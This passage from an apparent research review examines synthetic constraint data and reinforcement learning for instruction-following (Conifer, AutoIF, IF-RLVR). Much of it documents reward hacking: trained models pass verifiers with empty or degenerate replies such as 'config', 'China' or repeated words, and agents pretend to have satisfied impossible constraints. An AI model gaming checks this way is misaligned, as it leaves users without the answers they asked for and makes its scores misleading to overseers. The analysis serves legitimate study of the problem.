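| Mistral 7B | Conifer | 50.8 | 44.9 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | None | 47.1 | 42.4 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | Conifer | 47.5 | 47.0 |

Evol-Instruct data brought no clear improvement on IFEval or FollowBench, so making instructions harder in general doesn't seem to teach a model to satisfy constraints. Conifer data helped, but the gains varied by model and test. It raised Mistral's IFEval score by 7.4 points and LLaMA 2's by only 0.4, while LLaMA 2 gained more than Mistral on FollowBench.

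Sun and colleagues also removed parts of the Conifer data. Without the 3,304 examples in which GPT-4 explains how a response meets its constraints or corrects one that doesn't, Mistral scored 44.2% on IFEval, hardly better than with no Conifer data. The other 10,302 conversations, which contain most of the constrained instructions, apparently did little by themselves to improve IFEval performance. Keeping only the 977 explanations brought the score to 49.4%. Learning what a constraint requires seems to help a model, as with reverse training in Crab.

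General preference data such as UltraFeedback can produce some of the same improvement. After DPO on UltraFeedback, the Mistral model trained only on conversations scored 48.2% on IFEval and the Conifer version scored 52.3%, a lead of 4.1 points compared with 7.4 before DPO.

Qi and colleagues report much larger gains for Crab, but they started from pretrained models with no instruction tuning. Mistral 7B rose from 19.6% to 51.6% on IFEval's loose measure. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, training on ordinary conversations alone brought a Mistral 7B model to 43.4%, so the constraint data probably accounts for only about eight of the 32 points. Crab scored slightly higher than Conifer on IFEval and slightly lower on FollowBench. Within FollowBench, it scored much higher on mixed constraints but much lower on style, which varied little in its seed responses.

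Half of the instructions in Crab's training data also include one to three solved examples. Removing the examples lowered the model's average over the two benchmarks from 48.9% to 47.0%, mainly because it did worse on FollowBench, at both the easier and harder levels.

AutoIF is a better test of transfer, because Dong and colleagues trained only on constraints that code can check and then tested on FollowBench, where an LLM judge scores many of the responses. Before this training, Qwen2-7B met 52.3% of FollowBench's constraints on average. After supervised tuning and online DPO with data from Qwen2-72B, it met 56.6%. With data from GPT-4, it met 55.7%, even though that data raised its IFEval score by 15.9 points and the Qwen2-72B data raised it by only 3.0. So a large gain on IFEval doesn't predict a large gain on FollowBench.

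AutoIF's effect may be larger than these comparisons suggest. Training Qwen2-7B on shared conversations without added constraints lowered its IFEval score from 43.6% to 33.5% and its FollowBench score from 52.3% to 50.5%. AutoIF takes its requests from the same kind of conversation, so the added constraints and filtering more than offset that loss. Larger models improved too, even when they generated their own training data. On FollowBench, Qwen2-72B-Instruct rose from 62.9% to 67.5% and LLaMA3-70B-Instruct from 60.9% to 66.5%. Both gained only about two points on IFEval.

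### Reinforcement learning

IF-RLVR produces larger gains on checkable constraints, even in models that already do well. Pyatkin and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model trained with supervised tuning and DPO. IF-RLVR raised its score from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. The IFBench gain is larger in points, but IF-RLVR removed only 26% of the model's failures on IFBench and 59% on IFEval. The final published Tülu 3 model, whose training already included a round of RLVR, scored only 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

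The breakdown by type shows where the model improved.

| Benchmark | Type of constraint | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Letter case | 82.9 | 92.0 |
| IFEval | Format | 94.2 | 99.2 |
| IFEval | Keywords | 79.3 | 95.4 |
| IFEval | Length | 68.6 | 89.3 |
| IFBench | Counting | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| IFBench | Format | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| IFBench | Words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| IFBench | Sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |

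The largest improvement, from 7.0% to 48.1%, was on constraints about words. Some of this gain may not reflect greater skill, because a model can meet some of these constraints more easily by writing less. For instance, one IFBench prompt forbids repeating any word more than five times, which is hard in a full explanation but trivial in a one-word answer.

Other instruction-tuned models also improved on IFBench. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 31.3% to 45.9%, and OLMo 2, another open model from the Allen Institute for AI, rose from 16.7% to 44.6%.

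Pretrained models also did well when IF-RLVR was their only post-training. The pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, prompted to reason before answering, reached 53.7% on IFBench, almost eight points more than the instruction-tuned version. Pyatkin and colleagues credit the reasoning, but some of the advantage may come from the longer output limit, which was 10,240 tokens for the pretrained models and 2,048 in the standard set-up. A model can evidently score well on IFBench and still be a poor assistant. The trained Qwen model scored only 15.3% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, because it had no other post-training.

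In 2025, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50% on IFBench. The best models trained with IF-RLVR beat most of the leading models of the time, but not OpenAI's o3. Those scores are more than a year old, and developers have since released several generations of stronger models. People still use IFBench to compare models. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation platform Artificial Analysis assesses instruction-following only by IFBench's constraint satisfaction scores.

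### Learning a skill or memorising templates

A model might score well on IFEval because it has learned to count, format and place words, or because it has memorised what 25 particular verifiers accept. Pyatkin and colleagues varied the training constraints in several ways that help tell these explanations apart.

**Familiar and unfamiliar templates.** In one experiment, models were trained on all 29 IFTrain templates plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, while the score on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar templates, depended less on that number. Part of a high IFEval score therefore comes from practising IFEval's own templates, and that practice helps little with new ones.

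The experiment comparing DPO with GRPO supports this. Its GRPO run raised the Tülu 3 DPO model's IFEval score by more than three-quarters as much as the main run did, but raised its IFBench score by only about a quarter as much.

The improvement on IFBench is good evidence against pure memorisation, since nearly all of the benchmark's templates were new to the model. But the same team wrote IFTrain and IFBench, and both cover skills such as copying, counting and formatting. IFBench therefore tests whether a model can apply these skills to new templates, which is easier than handling a different kind of constraint.

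Pyatkin and colleagues varied the maximum number of constraints per training prompt from one to six. Models trained with up to five or six constraints did better on both IFEval and IFBench than those trained with up to three. IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two, so the improvement didn't come simply from training on prompts that resembled the test.

Models have more difficulty following constraints in combination. When Ye and colleagues tested 18 models on MulDimIF, average accuracy fell from 80.82% with one category of constraint to 36.76% with four. Training on combinations might therefore teach a model to satisfy several requirements at once. But each response to a prompt with six constraints also gives the model practice on six constraints instead of one, so any improvement could come from the larger amount of practice.

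In another experiment, the training and test prompts used the same templates with different numbers. For a limit on the number of sentences, the training values ranged from 20 to 40 and the test values from 1 to 20. Models trained on the different range consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test values did as well as those trained on the test range, and often better.

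If the model had learned a general procedure for counting sentences, the change of range should have mattered less. It may have memorised the training values, or those values may have given it little practice. A typical answer has fewer than 20 sentences, so a model can satisfy "at most 30 sentences" without counting. If all 16 responses to a prompt pass, that prompt gives GRPO no training signal. Under either explanation, developers who want a general skill should include values that are hard to meet.

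Pyatkin and colleagues also left four IFEval categories out of the training data, one at a time, and tested on the full benchmark. Leaving out length or keywords hurt performance most, while leaving out letter case or format made almost no difference.

The experiment gives only weak evidence that skill transfers between categories. Training on other constraints may also teach a model to handle case and format, but the Tülu 3 DPO model already met 94.2% of IFEval's format constraints before IF-RLVR, so it had little left to learn about them. It had more room to improve on length (68.6%) and keywords (79.3%), and it needed direct practice on both.

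Users sometimes add a constraint after the model has already answered. IFBench has one version that states the constraint at the start and another that asks the model to rewrite its answer to meet a new constraint. The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did on both versions after different kinds of training.

| Training prompts | IFBench, single message | IFBench, rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Single message | 45.9 | 71.7 |
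| Rewriting | 34.7 | 68.6 |
| Both | 54.8 | 72.9 |

Training on rewriting barely improved the model's score on single messages, which was 31.3% before training. Training on single messages, however, made the model at least as good at rewriting as training on rewriting did. Rewriting is presumably easier because the answer already exists and the model can concentrate on the constraint. With a single message, it has to work out the answer and meet the constraint at the same time. Training on a mixture of both kinds of prompt gave the best results on single messages.

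### Beyond checkable constraints

All these experiments use constraints that a program can check. Two sets of results differ on how well models trained with reinforcement learning handle a wider range of constraints.

Guo and colleagues found that IFDecorator improved scores on both IFEval and FollowBench for all four models they trained. The table gives the changes in percentage points. Each FollowBench level has only about 164 instructions, so the table gives one average for the levels with one or two constraints and another for those with three to five.

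| Model | IFEval | FollowBench, 1–2 constraints | FollowBench, 3–5 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +11.1 | +2.0 | +5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | +6.3 | −2.1 | +6.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | +2.2 | −0.3 | +1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | +8.0 | +2.5 | +5.3 |

Most of the improvement was on the more complex instructions. This may be because the models already did fairly well on simple ones, and because the pipeline selects training instructions that are hard but possible. The average over 12 benchmarks of general ability changed by between −0.1 and +1.1 points, so the training didn't weaken the models' knowledge, mathematics or programming.

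Yoon and colleagues tested a plainer form of IF-RLVR on five configurations: Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, each with and without reasoning before the answer, and the 8B Tülu 3 DPO model. They trained on the dataset Pyatkin and colleagues had released with IFBench, and the reward was the share of constraints that passed the programs' checks.

They then tested the models on FollowBench and two other benchmarks with broad criteria. AdvancedIF scores responses against rubrics written by experts. ComplexBench combines constraints through conditions and sequences, and scores word use, meaning, usefulness and format separately. Across five models and nine measures, models trained with IF-RLVR scored higher than their starting models in only 14 of 45 comparisons. The table shows seven measures, averaged over the five models.

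| Measure | Before | After | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench, constraint satisfaction | 27.0 | 44.9 | 5 of 5 |
| AdvancedIF, all criteria met | 28.3 | 27.6 | 2 of 5 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 62.0 | 59.7 | 1 of 5 |
| ComplexBench, word use | 61.3 | 57.1 | 0 of 5 |
| ComplexBench, meaning | 61.1 | 57.2 | 0 of 5 |
| ComplexBench, usefulness | 57.7 | 51.4 | 0 of 5 |
| ComplexBench, format | 53.4 | 56.0 | 4 of 5 |

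The same training strongly raised satisfaction of checkable constraints on IFBench, which isn't one of the three benchmarks in the count of 45. On ComplexBench, scores improved on average only for format, which is closest to the training constraints. Scores for word use fell in all five models, even though the training data included many keyword constraints.

Lower scores on these benchmarks may reflect worse responses overall rather than a weaker ability to recognise or meet constraints. Response quality also fell in all five models, and an answer that leaves out most of the content will fail criteria on meaning and usefulness. The count of 45 also overstates the evidence, because several measures score the same responses and some differences are tiny. For example, the count includes as a loss the reasoning version of Qwen3-1.7B's drop from 23.88% to 23.63% on AdvancedIF. But usefulness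 fell by 6.3 points on average, a decline too large and consistent to attribute to chance.

Reasoning seems to have made the training less harmful. The two configurations that reasoned before answering produced nine of the 14 improvements. At each model size, the reasoning version improved on three more measures than the version without reasoning. This fits Pyatkin and colleagues' finding that reasoning models did better on new constraints, although reasoning helped their models on a test of checkable constraints only.

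### Why the results differ

Guo and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues both used GRPO, but they differed in almost everything else that could affect transfer.

| | Guo and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What earns the reward | Passing programs, an LLM judge's checklist and a check on the intent of the instruction | Passing programs |
| Form of the reward | All or nothing | Share of constraints met |
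| Training prompts | 3,625, selected for difficulty | 95,373, with one to five sampled constraints |
| Size of models | 7 to 32 billion parameters | 1.7 to 8 billion parameters |

The verifiers are probably an important part of the explanation. Guo and colleagues rewarded their models for satisfying soft constraints, and FollowBench contains many soft constraints, so part of the improvement comes from direct practice rather than transfer from checkable constraints. They also used an intent check to withhold the reward from responses that ignored the request.

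Peng and colleagues' experiments with VERIF offer a closer comparison because they changed the verifiers but kept the training instructions the same. Their code-only reward also lowered the score on a wider range of constraints. However, most of the constraints in their data were soft, so the code-only reward covered less of each instruction than it would in Pyatkin and colleagues' data, where every constraint is checkable.

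AutoIF shows that practice on checkable constraints doesn't have to harm performance on other constraints. Dong and colleagues also used programs as verifiers in AutoIF, but their models improved on FollowBench. During supervised tuning, the models imitated a capable model's complete answers, filtered to remove those that fitted the request poorly, so they practised answering requests as well as meeting constraints. In Yoon and colleagues' version of IF-RLVR, only a weak KL penalty encouraged the model to keep its earlier way of answering.

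### What changes inside the model

Ye and colleagues used GRPO to train models on 7,906 of their checkable instructions, and report that the models became significantly better at following instructions without losing general ability. After examining the models' parameters, they attribute the gains mainly to changes in the attention modules, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. They believe the trained models focus more effectively on the constraints.

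In the landlord's case, this would mean that "under 40 words" has a stronger influence on each word of the notice. That could improve the model's skill at keeping to the limit. But it could also weaken the influence of the words about Tuesday's water supply, in which case the model's priorities would have changed too. To tell the two effects apart, researchers would need to measure whether the request loses influence as the constraint gains it, and whether the answers get worse as a result.

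## Do trained models put the constraint before the request?

In most experiments where the reward comes entirely from constraint verifiers, models answer the request less well after training. Several teams have measured this by scoring each response separately for the constraints and for how well it answers the request. Nearly all of them studied IF-RLVR, so their results are weak evidence about supervised tuning on the same data.

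### Early signs in Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues gave the first warning when they introduced RLVR. They ran it separately on mathematics problems and on constrained instructions, trying four values of β, which sets the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, from 0.1 down to 0.01. In each case the model passed more of the verifier's checks and did better on the matching benchmark, but its average over all benchmarks didn't always rise. A lower β let the model move further from the reference policy, which usually lowered the average, though they showed this mainly with the mathematics runs.

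They read the responses from the constrained-instruction runs and found over-optimisation (reward hacking) in some of the models that had moved furthest. They printed sample responses but didn't report how common such responses were.

The released Tülu 3 model shows little sign of the problem. Only half of its roughly 30,000 RLVR prompts had constraints, and the team released a checkpoint from before the run ended. The model's constraint-following also improved very little.

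### Scoring the answer without the constraint

Pyatkin and colleagues trained the same DPO model much harder on constraints alone. They explain the effect with the example of a user who asks for a tiramisu recipe and adds that no word may appear more than once. They say many models would put the recipe first, while models trained with IF-RLVR tend to put the constraint first.

A recipe can meet the constraint: "Dip sponge fingers in coffee. Whisk mascarpone with sugar and egg yolks. Layer both, dust cocoa, chill overnight." It lacks quantities, but a cook could use it. The single word "Tiramisu" would also pass the check and is much easier to write.

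Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the quality of a model's responses before and after training. On both IFEval and IFBench prompts, GPT-4.1 rated the responses from before training higher, although the trained model met more constraints.

The loss also appeared on ordinary requests. The table compares the DPO model with the released Tülu 3 model and with the model Pyatkin and colleagues trained on constraints. AlpacaEval 2 uses an LLM judge to compare a model's responses to general requests with a reference model's responses.

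| Benchmark | DPO model | Released Tülu 3 | After IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 82.4 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 28.9 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 84.3 | 87.6 | 83.2 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 68.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 |

DPO had raised the AlpacaEval score from 12.4 to 33.5, and IF-RLVR undid more than half of that gain. The model had apparently learned a habit that carried over to AlpacaEval, where the requests had no added constraints for it to satisfy at the expense of the answer. Mathematics and knowledge scores fell much less, which suggests that the model could still give good answers but did so less often.

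One published response to the flower-shop problem is an extreme example. The model wrote "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview" in bold, over and over. If the response ran to the required 972 words, it met every constraint, but it gave no price or profit.

Pyatkin and colleagues also looked at four existing models on IFBench. Of these, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 had the most positive correlation between constraint satisfaction and the judge's ratings, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had the most negative. They conclude that the Qwen model tends to focus on the constraint.

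### Trap instructions

A low rating from a judge can have many causes, so Guo and colleagues looked for specific tricks. They wrote instructions, which they call trip wires, that make cheating easy to do and easy to recognise. For example, an instruction might require a blog title in double angle brackets, "like <<title>>". A verifier that checks only for the brackets will pass a response that copies "<<title>>" without giving an actual title.

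They look for four patterns:

- **Format markers:** the response copies a placeholder such as "[name]".
- **Lists:** the response contains dummy entries with no content.
- **Repetition:** the response reaches a required count by repeating something trivial, such as "p p p".
- **Section markers:** the response copies the markers and doesn't write the sections.

The hack rate is the share of trap instructions on which the model shows at least one pattern:

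hack rate = (1 / |T|) · Σ 1[ d(I, R) is true for at least one d in D(I) ]

T is the set of trap instructions, and the sum runs over every instruction I in it. R is the model's response, D(I) is the list of patterns to check for that instruction, and d(I, R) is true if the response shows pattern d. The bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model responds to four trap instructions. It copies a placeholder in one response, and in another it repeats itself and writes dummy entries. Its hack rate is 2/4, or 50%, because a response counts only once even if it shows several patterns.

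Guo and colleagues used the traps only for monitoring, so the model received no reward for avoiding them. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with scripts as the only verifiers, the hack rate peaked at 65.74%. Adding an LLM judge's verdict on the soft constraints reduced it only slightly, and a KL penalty didn't prevent high rates either.

IFEval scores did not reveal the cheating. A model trained without the team's check on the intent of the instruction cheated more than the models trained with it, but scored 90.0%, higher than any of them.

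The traps were designed to elicit empty responses, so the peak doesn't mean that two-thirds of the model's ordinary responses were empty. But the patterns cover only tricks that the team had already noticed, and they might miss others, such as a one-word answer to a request for an explanation.

### Frontier models in 2026

Yoon and colleagues tested whether the trade-off also appears in the strongest current models. They measured constraint satisfaction on IFBench and had three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rate how well each response answered the request on a scale from 1 to 10. Response quality is the average of the three ratings.

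Models that satisfied more constraints tended to give lower-quality responses. To check whether those models were simply worse at answering, the team also gave them the requests without constraints, and all the models in this comparison answered well. Adding the constraint lowered the quality of every model's responses, with the largest drops among the models that satisfied the most constraints.

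DeepSeek V4 Pro provides the clearest example. Given one request by itself, it wrote a substantial explanation that averaged 9.33. When the same request came with the constraint that the response must include exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but averaged 2.00. The constraint limits how many numbers may appear, not how much explanation the model can write.

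Yoon and colleagues note that models trained with reinforcement learning for instruction-following tend to satisfy constraints well but produce low-quality responses. But these models also differ from others in size, data and many other ways, so the comparison can't show that the training is responsible.

The OLMo 3 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, allow a closer comparison because the institute published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues compared, the later checkpoint satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. The DPO checkpoint also assigned lower probability to the later checkpoint's responses as answers to the request alone.

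### Training on constraints alone

To isolate the effect of the training, Yoon and colleagues ran IF-RLVR themselves on the five model configurations described earlier. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while average response quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

The results for Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning show what the responses looked like. The log-likelihood is the average per token under the reference policy, given only the request.

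| Qwen3-1.7B on IFBench | Before | After IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | 22.22% | 41.44% |
| Response quality | 3.98 | 2.16 |
| Log-likelihood given the request alone | −1.50 | −5.91 |
| Length in tokens | 485 | 152 |

A log-likelihood of −1.50 corresponds to a typical probability of about 22% per token, and −5.91 to about 0.3%. The trained model was therefore writing text that its earlier version would seldom have produced in response to the request.

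Across the five configurations, constraints on words brought the largest gain in satisfaction, the largest fall in quality, and much shorter responses. These constraints were also the hardest for the models before training.

Some of the lost quality might be a reasonable trade-off for meeting a constraint that the model used to ignore. Yoon and colleagues therefore separated the prompts by whether the model passed the verifier before and after training. Quality fell by 2.05 points on average where the model had failed before and now passed, and it still fell by 1.26 points where the model passed both times.

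The 1.26-point drop is the strongest evidence that the models' priorities changed. On those prompts, the original model had already met the constraint and given a better answer, so meeting the constraint did not require a worse one.

In one example, a user asked for a Python function to be explained without using any word more than five times. The original model described in a few sentences how the function builds a configuration class. This met the constraint and scored 7. The trained model's entire response was "config", which also met the constraint but scored 1.

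Another request was for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads in a list, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The original model defined all four but didn't use the marker, and scored 5. The trained model used the marker correctly but listed only the four names without defining them, and scored 1.

### The same collapse in another laboratory

In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) at the AI company AI21 Labs found a similar pattern. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain data using GRPO, with a reward of 1 if the response met every constraint and 1/256 otherwise. Every ten training steps, they evaluated 200 of the model's responses to prompts it hadn't trained on.

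| Training step | Median length of response | Responses under 30 words with a reward of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 114 words | Not given |
| 180 | 28.5 words | 28.5% |
| 390 | 18 words | 38% |

One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times. The model wrote only "China" and received the full reward. Another prompt asked how many solutions an equation has under three sets of conditions, and required quotation marks nested at least three levels deep. The response was a long run of numbers in quotation marks that climbed to 427, but the answer to the first part alone is 1,771.

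The effect on other tests was much smaller. After 180 steps, the score on IFBench rose from 27.0% to 43.0%, while the scores on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which have broader criteria, fell by 1.8 and 0.8 points. Those small declines could be partly due to chance. The model may have kept much of its usual behaviour on prompts that looked less like its training data, though the larger drop on AlpacaEval in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment suggests that this can't be relied on.

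As a control, Goldstein and colleagues also trained a model on prompts similar in form to IFTrain's, but with a reward that covered the required content as well as the checkable constraints. Its responses didn't collapse in length, which suggests that the problem comes from the incomplete reward rather than from attaching constraints to a prompt. The control is imperfect because the model had to write documents on encyclopedia topics, a task that invites longer responses than many of IFTrain's requests.

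### What the reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. Let p(y | x, c) be the probability that an ideal assistant gives response y to request x with constraints c. There are two ways to write the probability that the response is y and the constraints hold, given the request:

p(y | x, c) · p(c | x) = p(c | y, x) · p(y | x)

Dividing by p(c | x) and taking logarithms gives

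log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x)

The first term on the right measures whether the response meets the constraints. The second measures how likely the response is given the request alone. The third doesn't contain y, so it is the same for every response and doesn't affect which is best.

The verifier's reward represents only the first term. For a hard constraint, p(c | y, x) is 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails, so its logarithm is 0 or minus infinity. All passing responses therefore score the same on this term, and only the second term, which the reward omits, can distinguish a good answer from an empty one.

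In the landlord's case, x is the request for the notice, and c is the pair of constraints on length and "sorry". The log-likelihoods in this table are invented, but two of them are close to those measured for Qwen3-1.7B.

| Response | log p(c given y, x) | Log-likelihood per token, request alone | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful notice, 25 words, two apologies | 0 | −1.5 | 10 |
| "Sorry, sorry." | 0 | −6.0 | 10 |
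| Long notice, 60 words, no apology | Minus infinity | −1.0 | 0 |

The verifier correctly rejects the long notice but can't tell the other two apart. Their log-likelihoods can be used to distinguish them, because an assistant that had seen only the request would be far more likely to write text like the careful notice than like the other.

The table uses an average per token, as Yoon and colleagues do in their experiments, but Bayes' rule uses the probability of the whole response, which falls with each extra token. If the careful notice has 30 tokens, its total is −45. If "Sorry, sorry." has four, its total is only −24, so the strict formula would rank the apology higher. The derivation shows that the reward leaves out the request, but it doesn't show that average likelihood is the right measure of a good answer. A model can also raise its average likelihood by repeating itself.

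### Why the KL penalty may not be enough

The KL penalty still makes training depend indirectly on the request, because the reference policy is conditioned on the full instruction. A rough calculation shows why this can fail.

For the released 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, Lambert and colleagues set β to 0.05 and gave 10 points for a pass. Suppose the reference policy, given the landlord's full instruction, assigns "Sorry, sorry." a log-probability of −24, which is a probability of about one in 26 billion. A model that always wrote it would have a KL divergence of 24 from the reference policy, so the penalty would be 0.05 × 24 = 1.2 points, leaving 8.8 of the 10.

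Now suppose another model writes proper notices much as the reference policy does, so its penalty is almost zero, but one notice in five is over 40 words or has only one "sorry". Its average reward is about 8, which is less than the empty apology earns. Proper notices earn more only if at least 88% of them meet the constraints.

A model that could count perfectly would gain nothing by writing "Sorry, sorry.", because a proper notice would earn the full reward with a smaller penalty. The incentive to write such a short reply is strongest when a constraint is hard for the model to meet in a full answer but easy to meet in a very short one. This matches the results for constraints on words, where the models had the most difficulty and the quality of their answers fell the most.

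### Could the constraints themselves be to blame?

Some constraints make a good answer difficult or impossible. The best tiramisu recipe would repeat words such as "the" and "sugar", and a judge that hasn't seen the constraint will mark down the shorter recipe that follows it for missing details. Pyatkin and colleagues' manual checks of IFBench should have removed the impossible cases, but not those where the constraint only makes the answer worse.

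This objection most weakens the comparison between frontier models. A model that ignores a constraint can give its usual answer and keep its high rating, whereas obeying the constraint can make the answer worse. Models that obey more often would therefore have lower average quality even if they all answered as well as the constraints allowed. The DeepSeek example shows that some responses are far worse than the constraints require, but it is a single prompt.

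The objection also applies to the 2.05-point fall on prompts where the model went from failing to passing. It is much weaker for the 1.26-point fall on prompts the model passed both times, because the original responses show that a better answer was possible under the same constraint.

### Could the judges simply prefer long answers?

Yoon and colleagues used the same judging prompt as Pyatkin and colleagues, which covers helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. Depth here means covering the topic thoroughly and in sufficient detail, so a short answer will often lose marks for depth even if it is all the user needed. Neither team describes adjusting the ratings for length, so part of the measured decline may reflect brevity alone.

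But a bias toward longer responses can't fully explain the results. In another of Yoon and colleagues' experiments, a different reward made Qwen3-1.7B's responses more than three times as long, from 485 to 1,677 tokens, mostly through repetition. Their quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91, so GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't simply rewarding length. Some failures are also obvious without a judge, such as "config" given as an explanation and "China" given as a chapter.

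The size of the decline is less certain than its direction. The fall from 4.51 to 2.96 could reflect many answers that became somewhat too brief and a smaller number that became useless, but we can't tell the proportions from an average. Goldstein and colleagues' figure of 38% is a rough upper limit on the share of responses in their run that were very short and highly rewarded. Some of those may have been adequate answers to simple questions, and the figure doesn't include long nonsense such as the string of numbers.

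### How far the results extend

OLMo 3's reinforcement learning covered tasks besides constrained instructions, and any of them could have contributed to the decline in quality. For instance, a model that learns to give brief final answers to mathematics problems might become brief elsewhere. The three pairs show that the trade-off can persist in a full post-training programme, but not which part of the programme caused it. Mixing in other tasks doesn't reliably prevent it, although the released Tülu 3 model, which also trained on a mixture, kept its AlpacaEval score.

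The experiments that trained models on constraints alone give better evidence of the cause, but their models had at most 8 billion parameters. Larger models may more often be able to meet a constraint and still answer the request, and an empty response would then earn less extra reward. Frontier developers also combine several kinds of reward and seldom publish the details. There is therefore fairly good evidence that their models neglect requests, but only indirect evidence that synthetic constraint data is the reason.

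### Supervised tuning on the same data

The Bayes decomposition gives a reason to expect less harm from supervised tuning. This tuning raises the probability of the stored responses given both the request and the constraints, which is the whole left-hand side of the equation. The model therefore learns to neglect the request only if the stored responses neglect it.

There is little direct evidence either way. When Guo and colleagues applied supervised tuning and DPO to their constrained instructions, IFEval scores hardly changed, and they didn't report hack rates for the resulting models. Even a low hack rate would prove little, because a model that hasn't learned to pass more checks has probably not learned to cheat on them. Pyatkin and colleagues compared DPO with GRPO only on constraint satisfaction and gave no quality ratings for the DPO versions.

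Supervised tuning might still lower response quality, though less than IF-RLVR does. Qi and colleagues found that a strong model wrote less engaging and less complete responses under constraints, and a student that imitates those responses could inherit these weaknesses. To find out, researchers would need to train a model on supervised data that raises constraint satisfaction about as much as IF-RLVR does, then compare it with an IF-RLVR model using the same trap instructions and quality ratings.

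## Does such training weaken a model's grasp of what the user wants?

Falling quality scores can't show whether training on added constraints makes a model worse at inferring what a user is trying to achieve. The model that wrote only "config" when a user wanted a function explained gave a poor answer, but it may well have inferred what the user wanted. A model can also misread the user's purpose and still write a polished answer, such as a long notice for a landlord who wanted a text message. To test for this effect, researchers need instructions where following the literal wording and serving the user's purpose would lead to different answers.

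### Three tests of purposive reading

*Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to people who want to get around rules, distinguishes the letter of a rule from its spirit. A parent who takes a child's motorised wheelchair into a park that bans vehicles breaks the letter of the rule but not its spirit. A company that hides serious risks in dense footnotes violates the spirit of a rule while complying with its letter. Constraint verifiers check the letter, so a test of whether a model understands an instruction's purpose needs cases where following the letter isn't enough. The table gives three such cases, based on the landlord's notice.

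| Test | Instruction | Literal reader | Purposive reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constraint defeats the point of the request | "Tell tenants that the water will be off on Tuesday. Don't mention any day or date." | Writes "The water will be off for a while." | Leaves a blank for the date and explains it, or asks what the ban is for |
| Two constraints conflict | "Use under 40 words, in three paragraphs of at least 20 words each." | Breaks one constraint without saying so | Keeps the one that seems to matter more and says so, or asks |
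| A requirement goes unstated | "Email the notice to all my tenants." | Shows every tenant all the other tenants' addresses | Hides the addresses |

Whether the model should ask the user depends on how much it can work out for itself. The landlord who bans dates may want a form to reuse, in which case leaving a blank is a reasonable guess. If the landlord has mentioned text messages, the 40-word limit probably matters more than the paragraphs. Hardly any landlord would want to share the tenants' addresses, so asking about that would only be a nuisance. The model should ask about the missing hours, because only the landlord knows them.

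*AgentHabit* (2026) sorts agents' responses to impossible combinations of constraints into four kinds: saying that the request is impossible, saying so and offering an alternative, silently changing the request, and pretending to have satisfied it. But some apparent conflicts can be resolved sensibly. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reconciles "Be concise" with "provide detailed explanations" by adding an instruction to focus on key information, in precise language, without leaving out necessary details.

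### The argument that the data does harm

Real users have reasons for their constraints, so a constraint is a clue to the user's goal. If g is the goal, x the request and c the constraint, Bayes' rule gives

p(g | x, c) = p(c | g, x) · p(g | x) / p(c | x)

Suppose 10% of landlords who request a notice want to send it as a text message. If 60% of those landlords set a short word limit, and only 10% of the others do, then a short limit raises the probability that a landlord wants a text message from 10% to 40%. But when a program draws the limit at random, p(c | g, x) equals p(c | x), so the probability stays at 10%. Inferring the reason for a constraint never helps a model trained on such prompts, so the model might learn not to infer it.

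Some pipelines even produce constraints that go against any likely purpose. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) describes a method that reverses the constraints a response breaks, so that the response satisfies them. One constraint required encouragement if the user mentioned failed attempts, and the model reversed it to require criticism. The paper lists this as a bad case, but the reversal it gives as correct is "do not give encouragement", which few users would want either.

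Filters also remove many of the instructions that would call for judgement. Under *SEIF*'s filter prompt, the judge should reject only provable contradictions and treat a tight word limit or poor writing as mere difficulty. It would therefore reject the landlord's three paragraphs but keep the ban on dates, because a response can satisfy that ban. The model would practise obeying a constraint that defeats the request, but not pointing out a conflict. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) describes a pipeline designed to avoid conflicts from the start by letting the model choose suitable constraint types from a prepared list.

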